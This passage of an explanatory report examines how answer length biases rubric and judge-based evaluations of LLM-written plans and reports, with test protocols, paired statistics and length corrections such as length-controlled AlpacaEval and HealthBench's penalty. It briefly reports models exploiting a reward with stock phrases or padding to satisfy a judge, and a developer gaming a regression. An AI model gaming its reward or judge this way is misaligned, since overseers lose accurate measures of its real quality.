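Health-SCORE's tenth criterion penalises answers that are long, redundant or verbose, but this can't explain why answers became shorter in all three versions of the model that Yang and colleagues trained. Answers shortened to 425 tokens in the version trained on physicians' rubrics for each request, which did not include this general criterion. They averaged 601 tokens in the version trained on five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The tenth criterion may account for some of the difference between 425 tokens and the 364 reached with Health-SCORE.

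The type of task may also explain why training lengthens some answers and not others. In one example, a user described a child's ear infection and asked for the information as a clinical note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, while the trained model returned a short note with only the facts supplied. Adding text to a note like this can easily break a criterion against invented information, and instructions about wording or format can also make additions risky. An open medical question leaves far more room for relevant additions.

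A short checklist is not enough to keep answers focused. The science rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* averaged only 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, and the trained model's science answers still became more redundant. The number of criteria may matter too, because a long checklist gives a model more ways to earn points by adding material.

Adding a single criterion against digressions, which required the model to answer the question and stay within its scope, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 but reduced average length only from 11,700 characters to 10,600. The researchers also tried tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the reward for formatting and duplicates, but answers came out slightly longer, at 12,400 characters.

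A criterion against verbosity also depends on a judge that can recognise verbose answers. In a separate test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash identified 14 of 20 answers that were too brief but only 2 of 14 that were too verbose. A model scored by such a judge could pad its answers and usually lose no points for it.

These studies also used different models, amounts of training and penalties for moving away from the original model, so the table can't show which feature changed the length. A cleaner experiment would train one model several times on the same requests, changing only the share of absence criteria. Running Health-SCORE with and without its tenth criterion would show how much of the reduction came from penalising length. Yang and colleagues warn that answers can also get shorter because a model has learned to exploit the reward in other ways, such as using stock phrases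 that satisfy the judge.

### What developers publish about length

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In versions from 2025, it asked for thorough work that people can use immediately, such as a complete email, but warned that redundant text wastes the reader's time and the developer's money. This guidance would support a 2,500-word library plan if the staff needed all of it, and a shorter one otherwise.

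In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and removed much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. The revised version keeps an important role for instructions, which are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. If the director asks for 1,000 words, the model should therefore treat that as part of the task. The model has to judge how much the staff need when the director gives no length, and its training may have taught it to write more.

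## Generating documents under comparable conditions

If the director's request gives no length, the plan's length depends on the wording of the request, the amount of reasoning, the search tools and the output limit, as well as on the model's training. When these settings differ between two models, scoring the plans can't separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the models.

### Settings to fix or report

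The director should write down these settings before generating any plans.

| Setting | What to record | How it can change a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text and any attached files | A word such as "detailed" asks for length |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the request) | The full text, if known | It may call for brief answers or a certain format |
| Model version | The exact identifier and the date | Developers can update a model without renaming it |
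| Reasoning effort | The level, even if it is the default | More reasoning can improve a plan, but may leave less room for it |
| Verbosity | The level, if the model has this setting | It makes answers shorter or longer |
| Output limit | The number of tokens, and whether reasoning counts | A low limit cuts the plan off |
| Search tools | Which tools, and how many searches | More material can mean a longer plan |
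| Samples | How many plans per request, and which ones count | Picking the best of several flatters a model |
| Access | App or programming interface | An app may add instructions, tools and memories of earlier chats |

The prompt alone can change how models rank. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues gave eight models the same research ideas in four set-ups. One was a one-line request for a "detailed research plan", followed by section titles. Another added fuller instructions, and a third also included an example plan. In the fourth, the model could search for papers and read summaries of them. The table shows average rubric scores for three of the models.

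| Model | One line | Fuller instructions | Example plan | Search tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 47.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored two points higher than GPT-4.1 with the one-line prompt and 12 points lower with search tools. GPT-5 scored about the same in every set-up, but its lead over GPT-4.1 was 27 points in one and 14.5 in another because GPT-4.1's score changed.

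Search tools can change a report's length even more than its score. On 24 of the DRBench Pro requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 1,437 words in the benchmark's own set-up and 7,130 in LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source research system. A typical length for DeepSeek reports is therefore of little use without the name of the system that ran the model.

A model with a search tool can also find the source a rubric was based on. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues noticed in small trials that a search engine could retrieve the paper behind a rubric from the research idea alone. They blocked that paper, every paper citing it and anything published after the conference's deadline. If the director based a rubric on a published account of another library's move, a model with web access might find that account.

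Reasoning effort is difficult to equalise because "high" at one company isn't the same as "high" at another. Defaults differ even between models from the same company, as they do at Anthropic. The director could leave every model at its default, which is what most users get, or set each to its highest level to see the best it can do. Either choice is reasonable if the report of the results lists the effort levels and the cost of generating each plan.

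Some models have a separate setting for verbosity. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 in 2025, which can be set to low, medium or high. For models without one, the only way to ask for a shorter plan is in the prompt. The names, levels and defaults of these settings change between releases, so the director should copy them from each model's documentation on the day of the test.

Whether to test an app or a programming interface depends on which one the library's staff will use. A programming interface gives the director more control, but its results may not predict what an app will produce. When testing apps, the director should turn memory off and start a new chat for each plan. If one model is tested in its app and another through a programming interface, differences between their plans could come from the kind of access rather than the model.

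### When an output limit cuts off a plan

Developers who use OpenAI's current interface can cap the length of a response with a setting called max_output_tokens. The text stops when it reaches the cap, even in the middle of a sentence, and for reasoning models the reasoning tokens count towards the cap. There is no equivalent setting for a minimum, so anyone who needs at least 2,000 words has to ask for them in the prompt.

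Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and Plan B's model uses 2,000 of them for reasoning. The remaining 2,000 tokens fit about 1,540 of the plan's 2,500 words, so it breaks off about three fifths of the way through. If the 16 criteria the full plan meets are spread evenly over the text, the shortened plan meets about ten, and its completeness falls from 80% to 50%. Plan A needs only 1,300 tokens, so it fits under the cap with the same amount of reasoning, and its completeness stays at 60%. A grader who doesn't know about the cap would conclude that Plan A's model writes more complete plans.

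Raising the reasoning effort could make this worse. If the model used 3,000 tokens for reasoning, there would be room for only about 770 words of Plan B.

Programming interfaces normally report why a response ended, so the director can check whether a plan hit the cap. In an app, the only clue may be an unfinished sentence or a missing last section. The director should raise the cap and regenerate any plan that hit it. A plan that the model ended early without reaching the cap should stay in the results, because the staff could get one like it.

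### Three ways to handle length

Suppose the director asks for plans of three lengths, several times each, and gets these average completeness scores (the figures are invented):

| Requested length | Model that wrote Plan A | Model that wrote Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 60% | 52% |
| 1,750 words | 71% | 69% |
| 2,500 words | 76% | 80% |

If the director doesn't specify a length, Plan A's model writes about 1,000 words and Plan B's about 2,500. If these documents score the same as ones written when the director asks for those lengths, Plan B's model wins by 80% to 60%. This default-length design measures what users get when they don't mention length, so it suits a director who expects the staff to type a request and use whatever comes back. It doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap comes from Plan B's model writing more.

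When every model is given the same target word count, the test measures how well each one chooses what to include. At 1,000 words, Plan A's model leads by 8 points, which matters if the library's board will read only two pages. That result would mislead a director who needs a full working plan, because the other model leads by 4 points at 2,500 words.

Using several length targets shows how completeness changes as a model writes more. Between 1,000 and 2,500 words, completeness rises by 28 points for Plan B's model and 16 for Plan A's, so the better choice depends on the length the director needs. This design takes the most work because three targets require three times as many plans as one. The director can measure factual precision on the same plans.

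A target length helps only if models follow it. *LIFEBENCH* tested 26 models on 10,800 requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. Most models followed short targets reasonably well but had trouble with long ones, often writing far too little, stopping early or refusing. Newer models may do better, but a comparison that sets a target length still has to report the length each model actually wrote.

### Shorter and longer plans in Idea2Plan

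To check how much Idea2Plan scores depend on length, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues used the prompt to ask models to keep their plans below a maximum length (a soft limit). In separate runs, they allowed longer plans than usual.

Under the length limit, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote shorter plans and still had the two highest scores. When longer plans were allowed, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote more and their scores rose, but GPT-5 stayed first.

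The gains suggest that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini normally leave out some content they could have supplied, so their usual scores partly reflect how much they write. But their shorter plans can't explain all of GPT-5's lead, because GPT-5 still led when its own plans were limited in length and when its competitors wrote longer ones. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues attribute that lead to better plans. Since the rubric measures coverage, the result more directly shows that GPT-5 fits more of the expected content into a limited space.

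### Reports of about 1,200 words in DRBench Pro

Huang, Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on research reports, using the seven models that search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. They chose 24 requests, one from each subject area, asked for about 1,200 words, and kept the research settings the same. The scores combine breadth and depth.

| Model | Original words | Words with target | Original score | Score with target | Change in points |
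|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.1% | 43.3% | −5.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.2% | 44.3% | −0.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | 45.1% | 41.9% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.2% | 38.2% | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.9% | 38.1% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.8% | 33.4% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.1% | 34.0% | +1.9 |

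With the target, the longest reports were 1.4 times as long as the shortest, down from 3.5 times, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 17 points to 11. Length probably explains part of the original gap, but large differences remained between reports of similar length. Qwen3.8 Max still beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5 points when both averaged about 1,200 words, down from 12 points originally.

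GLM 5.2 overtook Qwen3.8 Max for first place, but its lead was only one point and its reports were about 300 words longer. GLM exceeded the 1,200-word target by 25% and MiniMax by 12%, while Gemma fell 14% short. The other four models averaged within 4% of the target, and their order didn't change. The result is therefore weak evidence that GLM is better than Qwen at choosing content for a report of that length.

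Some of the score changes don't look like effects of length. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more and scored lower, and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5 points after cutting only 15% of its words. A length target may change what a model includes, but scores can also change when a model writes the same report again. Generating a second set of reports without the target would have shown how much scores vary for that reason.

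#### Does a common length change what the test measures?

The main DRBench Pro test does not require models to write to a common length. Huang, Yan and colleagues argue that covering more can take more space, and that requiring identical lengths would force models to compress and select, which would change what the benchmark evaluates.

A 1,200-word limit changes the test. With about 306 criteria per request, a report of that length has about four words for each, so it could not meet most of them. The result therefore depends heavily on which facts a model leaves out.

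Leaving the length open also affects the results. The longest reports in the main test averaged 14 times the length of the shortest, and the benchmark doesn't penalize length, so a default-length score reflects both how much a system can find and explain and how much it tends to write. People also need models to select content for a limited space, as the library's board would if it had ten minutes to read a plan. The objection is a good reason to keep the default-length test, but not a reason to omit the length-limited one, and Huang, Yan and colleagues ran both.

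A single length target can also favour some models by accident. To meet a 1,200-word target, Qwen3.8 Max had to cut nearly half its usual text and Gemma had to write almost twice as much as usual, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly had to change. Using several targets reduces this problem, because the comparison then depends less on which model's usual length is closest to any one target. The targets should be based on what readers need, and at least one should be long enough to cover most of the rubric.

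### Sampling error

Scores vary between runs, as lengths do, so Idea2Plan averages the scores of three plans for each idea and also reports the best of the three. With an example plan in the prompt, GPT-5-mini averaged 59.5% and GPT-5 averaged 63.2%. Their best plans averaged 64.4% and 68.1%, respectively. Comparing GPT-5-mini's best plans with GPT-5's average would therefore wrongly rank GPT-5-mini higher.

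The choice of requests also affects the measured gap between models. Claude Opus 5 beat Grok 4.5 by 6 points on all 144 DRBench Pro requests but by only 2 on one set of 24. In the samples that Huang, Yan and colleagues drew from their pool of 720 requests, the average error in a system's score was 1.5 points with 72 requests, 0.8 with 144 and 0.35 with 360. The last figure slightly understates the error, because a sample of 360 contains half the pool it is compared with.

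#### Comparing models request by request

Suppose the director tests two other models, G and H, on six requests and has each model write three plans per request. The table shows the average completeness of each set of three plans. The figures are again invented.

| Request | Model G | Model H | H − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library move | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| Staff rota | 45% | 49% | +4 |
| Street festival | 78% | 80% | +2 |
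| Flood response | 38% | 48% | +10 |
| Volunteer training | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| Roof repair | 55% | 62% | +7 |
| Average | 58% | 63% | +5 |

The festival is much easier for both models to plan than the flood response. If the director ignored which scores belong to the same request, these differences in difficulty would obscure the 5-point gap between the models. The standard error, which estimates how far the measured gap would typically be from its true value, would be 8.0 points.

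Using the last column removes most of that variation. The six differences have a standard deviation of 4.1, so

standard error = 4.1 ÷ √6 = 1.7

With six requests, the 95% confidence interval for Model H's lead extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.7 to 9.3 points. Model H is probably better on requests like these, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Without pairing, the interval would run from −13 to +23 points, and the director would learn almost nothing from the same 36 plans.

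The director could also count wins. Model H did better on five of six requests. In Idea2Plan, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each beat every older model on more than 90% of the papers. A count like this is easy to understand, but a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of 30.

#### Why 18 plans are not 18 independent tests

Each model wrote 18 plans, three for each of six requests, but the standard error uses a divisor of √6 rather than √18 because plans for the same request are not independent. The three plans for the flood response, for example, share a subject and a rubric, so they tend to do well or badly together. If each model had written exactly the same plan three times for every request, the extra copies would add no information, yet treating all 18 as independent would lower the standard error from 1.7 to 0.9. Averaging the plans for each request before comparing the models avoids this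 mistake.

The benefit of additional runs is limited, as this formula shows:

standard error = √((V₁ + V₂ ÷ m) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of requests and m is the number of plans that each model writes per request. V₁ is how much the true difference between the models varies from request to request, measured as a variance (the square of a standard deviation). V₂ is the variance in the difference when both models write new plans for the same request. If V₁ is 12 and V₂ is 14.4, which fits the table, the results are:

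| Requests | Plans per model for each request | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | Unlimited | 1.4 |
| 18 | 1 | 1.2 |

If each model writes 18 plans, using 18 different requests gives a more precise comparison than using six requests three times each. It is even more precise than using six requests with unlimited plans for each. Repeating a request is still useful, because a single plan can't show that a model stops early one time in five.

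Results for requests on the same topic can also be related. A system with a lot of information about the Cunard line may do well on all three of DRBench Pro's Cunard requests. The safest approach is to average the results within each topic and treat the benchmark as 48 independent comparisons rather than 144.

### A protocol for comparing three models on long plans

A director choosing between Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 could proceed as follows.

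1. Write 20 requests for long plans on unrelated subjects, similar to those the staff will need. Write a rubric for each before generating anything, and decide which score will be the main result.

2. Run every request with no length in the prompt and again with a target of about 1,500 words. With three plans per model each time, that makes 360 plans. To see how quality changes with length, repeat ten of the requests at 1,000 and 2,500 words, which adds 180.

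3. Use the programming interfaces, with the same prompt, no added system prompt and either no web search or the same search tool for every model. Leave effort and verbosity at their defaults. Record these settings, the exact model versions and the dates.

4. Try two requests that are not among the 20. Set the output cap at several times the largest number of tokens any model used, including reasoning, or at the model's maximum if that is lower.

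5. Generate the plans in random order within a few days, so that an update to one model is less likely to affect only part of the test. Start a new conversation for each plan. OpenAI's current interface doesn't return several answers to one request, so three plans take three separate requests. Repeat a run only after a technical fault or if it hits the cap, and keep a count of the repeats.

6. Remove reasoning and conversational text, then count the words. Don't trim plans that exceed the target, because that would remove their endings. Report each model's median length and how many of its plans came within 10% of the target.

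7. Remove the models' names, shuffle the plans and have the same person or model judge grade them all. Idea2Plan's main judge cost about 10 cents per plan, which would be $36 for 360. Have a person check a sample of the verdicts, and measure factual precision separately.

8. Analyse the plans with and without a target separately. Average each model's three scores for every request, subtract one model's average from another's, and calculate the standard error from the 20 differences. Three models make three pairs, which gives chance three opportunities to produce a false winner. To allow for this, require a lead of about 2.6 standard errors instead of the usual 2.1. If the scores vary as much as in the example of G and H, the standard error will be about 0.9 points, so treat a lead of less than 2.4 points as undecided.

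9. Publish the results for both conditions, even if they favour different models, together with the prompts, rubrics, settings and plans. If one model leads only when the length is open, compare the word counts before attributing its lead to better planning.

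## Checking and correcting scores for length

When the plans already exist and generating new ones at a common length would cost too much, an evaluator can still check whether the scores rise with length and then adjust them. The check takes little work, but adjusting is riskier because every method makes an assumption about the value of the additional words, and two reasonable assumptions can put different models first.

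### Checking for a link with length

The simplest check is the correlation between each document's length and its score. Across a mixed set of requests, this figure can mislead. Suppose three models each write a notice to staff and a plan for the library move, with these results (the figures are invented):

| Request | Shortest document | Middle document | Longest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to staff | 200 words, 78% | 300 words, 80% | 400 words, 82% |
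| Library move | 1,500 words, 58% | 2,000 words, 60% | 2,500 words, 62% |

Within each request, longer documents score higher, and the correlation between length and score is +1. Over all six documents it is −0.89, because the move needs longer documents and is harder to plan. Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would think that length lowered the score. Pooling can also make length look more helpful than it is, if the requests that need long documents are easy.

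The check within requests needs several documents per request. DEER, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, is large enough for both checks, with 800 reports from 16 systems on 50 tasks. With only 16 reports per task, chance alone typically moves a task's correlation by about 0.26. The average over all 50 tasks is much steadier, though not as steady as an average of 50 independent results, because the same systems wrote the reports for every task.

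It also helps to check different kinds of criteria separately. DEER applies the same 101 rubric items to every report. Some measure whether the required components are present, and others measure how well the report executes them. Longer reports should do better on the first kind, since covering more takes space. If they also do better on items about clarity or concision, it is worth checking whether the judge favors length itself.

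A judge can be biased toward longer documents even when the correlation between length and score is near zero, if the longer documents are also worse. A padding test can reveal this bias.

### The TREC length allowance

Researchers were correcting scores for length long before chatbots. In 2003 the question-answering track at TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, included questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" Assessors listed the facts that a good answer could contain and marked each one as vital or merely acceptable. Every listed fact in an answer earned it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

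allowance = 100 × listed facts in the answer

length score = 1 if the answer fits its allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ length

recall = vital facts in the answer ÷ all vital facts

F = (β² + 1) × length score × recall ÷ (β² × length score + recall)

TREC called the length score "precision", although it doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. The number β sets how much more recall counts than length, and it was 5 in 2003.

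We can apply this to the library plans by treating all 20 criteria as vital facts and assuming five characters per word, not counting spaces. Plan A meets 12 criteria, so its allowance is 1,200 characters. It is 5,000 characters long, so its length score is 0.24. Plan B has an allowance of 1,600 characters and a length of 12,500, so its length score is 0.13. With recall of 0.6 for Plan A and 0.8 for Plan B, their final scores are 0.57 and 0.67. If β were 1, Plan A would score higher, with 0.34 to Plan B's 0.22.

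With β at 5, length made little difference to scores in 2003 either. A simple baseline that returned whole sentences mentioning the subject outscored nearly every competing system, and the organisers lowered β to 3 the following year.

One advantage of the allowance is that short answers avoid a penalty but get no bonus. But the method assumes that every fact fits into 100 characters, or about 20 words, which suits a fact about a composer better than a fallback plan for a late building. The director would have to decide how many words a well-developed criterion needs, and could then give each criterion a different allowance.

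### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval tests models on the 805 everyday requests that Hu and colleagues also used. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

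P(model's answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(M + T + R))

M is the model's strength relative to the baseline. R allows for the request, since some requests are harder than others for the baseline. T is the length term:

T = φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) ÷ SD)

SD is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The function tanh is 0 when the lengths are equal and levels off towards 1 as the difference grows, so the second 1,000 extra words matter less than the first. After fitting the model, the researchers set T to zero and recalculate the win rate.

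Suppose a plan is 1,500 words longer than the baseline plan, SD is also 1,500, M is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and R is 0. Then T is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the judge prefers the longer plan 69% of the time. Setting T to zero lowers this to 55%.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a 55% win rate into 45%. Dubois and colleagues also fit each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

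To test the method, they asked models to answer as concisely as possible, normally, or with as much detail as possible. The table shows the concise and detailed conditions for four models.

| Model | Original win rate, concise | Original win rate, detailed | Corrected win rate, concise | Corrected win rate, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
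| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by writing in detail, compared with 15 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain rose slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread across prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure the spread relative to the win rates, so it fell partly because the corrected win rates are higher. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful content.

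The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not firmly established. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, was among the models that gained the most. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places.

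The method assumes that the regression can separate the effect of length from everything else that varies with it. The regression estimates φ for each model by comparing requests on which the model's answers were relatively long with requests on which they were relatively short. If the model writes more when it has more useful things to say, φ includes some of the benefit of that content, and the correction removes it. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, there are no data on how it performs at equal length, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

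A developer could also exploit the regression by cutting off answers to requests that the model handles badly. Those answers would be both short and bad, so the regression would attribute the poor results to length and raise the corrected score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty that keeps φ small unless the data clearly support a larger value, so the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. They found that the penalty didn't affect models whose developers weren't trying to cheat.

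### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar correction to votes in which users compare two anonymous models. A Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a score for each model. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adds four style features to this calculation: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headings, bold phrases and lists.

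P(first answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that the regression gives to that feature. For length, the difference is relative:

z₁ = (first length − second length) ÷ (first length + second length)

A 20-token difference in length scores 0.02 on this measure for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Li and colleagues then rescale each feature so that they can compare the weights.

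If Plans A and B have the same number of tokens per word, their lengths differ by 1,500 ÷ 3,500 = 0.43 on this scale. Suppose the model that wrote Plan B wins 60% of votes against the other model with plans of these lengths, and the weight for length is 0.5. That model's expected share of votes at equal length would be 55%.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

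Arena's regression uses one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate weight for each. A shared weight is estimated from far more data, but it assumes that voters reward an extra paragraph equally whichever model wrote it. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. Step-by-step explanations, for instance, could make answers both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length. They suggest randomised trials to address this.

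Arena has since made style control the default on its text leaderboard, so subtracting a length penalty from a score there would correct for length twice.

### AdapAlpaca

Hu and colleagues use no regression. Their method, AdapAlpaca, changes the opponent. It has a stock of reference answers in different length ranges, and it compares each answer with a reference from the same range. A 150-word answer faces another short answer, and a 700-word answer faces one of 600 to 800 words. The score is an ordinary win rate:

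win rate = comparisons won against references of similar length ÷ all comparisons

One reason to correct win rates for length is that a prompt can easily raise them. Hu and colleagues wrote a short instruction asking for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers. GPT-4's answers with the instruction won 70% of comparisons against its normal answers. The instruction also raised GPT-3.5's win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.5% to 29.9%, above that of Qwen1.5 72B, which did not have the instruction.

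Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to re-examine direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Earlier work had found that DPO makes answers longer. They compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. The training improved the win rate on both benchmarks, but by less on AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length, so some of the apparent gain on AlpacaEval came with the added length.

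AdapAlpaca doesn't assume a formula for the effect of length, but its references have to be equally good for their length, and its length ranges have to be narrow. A 790-word answer could still have an advantage over a 610-word reference in the same range.

Win rates from different length ranges also mean different things. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's short answers won far fewer comparisons than its long ones, so a model that writes briefly faces a weaker opponent. It could earn a higher win rate than a model whose longer answers people would prefer.

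The library plans show the same problem. Each model writes the better plan when both write at that model's usual length, so even after matching lengths, the director has to decide which length the staff need.

### The HealthBench adjustment

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed amount for every additional character. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, contains 525 requests from clinicians with rubrics to grade the answers. Its adjustment is

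adjusted score = s − c(L − 2,000)

where s is the rubric score from 0 to 1, L is the length of the final answer in characters and c is 0.0000294. On a scale from 0 to 100, every 500 characters above 2,000 cost 1.47 points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the reason: longer answers have more opportunities to meet criteria, and answers that are needlessly long are less useful to patients and clinicians.

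The formula raises the scores of short answers, so an answer of 1,500 characters gets 1.47 points more than its raw score. The models' prompts contain no details of the penalty, so a model can't adjust the length of its answers to suit the formula unless its developers have trained or instructed it to.

The constant comes from comparing scores and lengths when models answered at different levels of verbosity. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) later adapted this approach for their tests in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*.

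OpenAI reports these results for HealthBench Professional:

| Model | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |

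The adjustment doesn't change the order of these eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote shorter answers than GPT-5.5 and still had a higher raw score, so writing more can't explain the improvement.

The adjustment can matter more when comparing models from different companies. With reasoning turned off and GPT-5-mini as the judge, Claude Opus 5 scores 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.4 before adjustment. After adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 59.1 to 57.8. A slightly lower length penalty would put Claude Opus 5 back in front.

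Newer OpenAI models also have HealthBench results. OpenAI revised the figures for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September 2026 to correct a misconfiguration, so older copies of that model's system card are unreliable for these figures.

OpenAI's length penalty per 500 characters is 2.99 points for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for a harder selection called HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. The Consensus penalty is probably so small because models already score about 95 on that version, and a longer answer has hardly any points left to gain.

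On the original HealthBench, the length penalty moves GPT-5.1 from first to last among the eight models. Its score falls from 64.2 to 50.9 because its answers average 4,222 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers average 1,764 characters, and its score rises from 55.6 to 57.0.

### Applying the clinical penalty to the library plans

At six characters per word, including spaces, Plan A has 6,000 characters and Plan B has 15,000. Using completeness as the raw score and the constant for HealthBench Professional gives

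Plan A: 60 − 0.00294 × (6,000 − 2,000) = 48.2

Plan B: 80 − 0.00294 × (15,000 − 2,000) = 41.8

The constant is 0.00294 here because the scores run from 0 to 100. Plan B led by 20 points before the correction and trails by 6 after it. Because Plan B is 9,000 characters longer, its uncorrected score would have to be 26.5 points higher than Plan A's for the two to tie after the correction.

There is no good reason to accept this result. The penalty comes from clinical chat, where responses in OpenAI's table average between 3,200 and 4,900 characters. Plan B is about three times as long as the longest of these averages. If the same formula applied to all long documents, anything above 36,000 characters (about 6,000 words) would score below zero even if it met every criterion. Perplexity's reports in DRBench Pro average nearly 9,000 words, and a report of that length would lose about 153 points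 on a 100-point scale.

Med Evidence Bench, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, has its own constant and reference lengths. It includes 852 clinical scenarios with an explicit question and 365 that consist mainly of a patient's laboratory report. The researchers estimated the effect of length in four steps.

1. They drew a random third of each set, 284 scenarios and 122 laboratory reports.

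2. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answer each one three times. One prompt asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one simply for an interpretation and one for a detailed interpretation.

3. For each model and each set, they fitted a straight line through the three pairs of average length and average score. The slopes ranged from 4.2 to 7.9 points per 1,000 characters.

4. They averaged the slopes, giving both sets equal weight, which came to 5.75 points per 1,000 characters.

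The reference length is the median length of normal answers from all ten tested models, which is 1,151 characters for the scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. An answer of that length keeps its raw score. Shorter answers gain points, and longer ones lose points, although the penalty can't take a score below zero. Any answer with a critical safety error scores zero, however short it is.

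The ranking on laboratory reports didn't change. On the scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 44.2 to 45.6. Zhao, Yang and colleagues call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis, because they applied the average slope from two models to all ten, and say the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length. On the scenarios, DeepSeek's slope was nearly twice Qwen's, so the average may not fit either model.

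Their constant doesn't suit the library plans, and neither does OpenAI's. All the text in the benchmark is Chinese, so a penalty per character doesn't carry over to English. The director can still apply the method to the completeness scores already available for plans of 1,000, 1,750 and 2,500 words.

| Requested length | Model that wrote Plan A | Model that wrote Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 60% | 52% |
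| 1,750 words | 71% | 69% |
| 2,500 words | 76% | 80% |
| Slope per 1,000 words | 10.7 points | 18.7 points |

The average slope is 14.7 points per 1,000 words. Adjusting to a reference length of 1,750 words adds 11 points to Plan A's score and subtracts 11 from Plan B's, giving 71 and 69. The models got the same scores when the director asked for 1,750 words, but adjusted and measured scores would rarely agree so well in a real test.

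The reference length doesn't affect which plan wins, as long as no score reaches zero, because raising it by 500 words would add the same number of points to both plans. Only the slope can change their order, so the director should put most of the effort into estimating the slope.

### When longer plans deserve their higher scores

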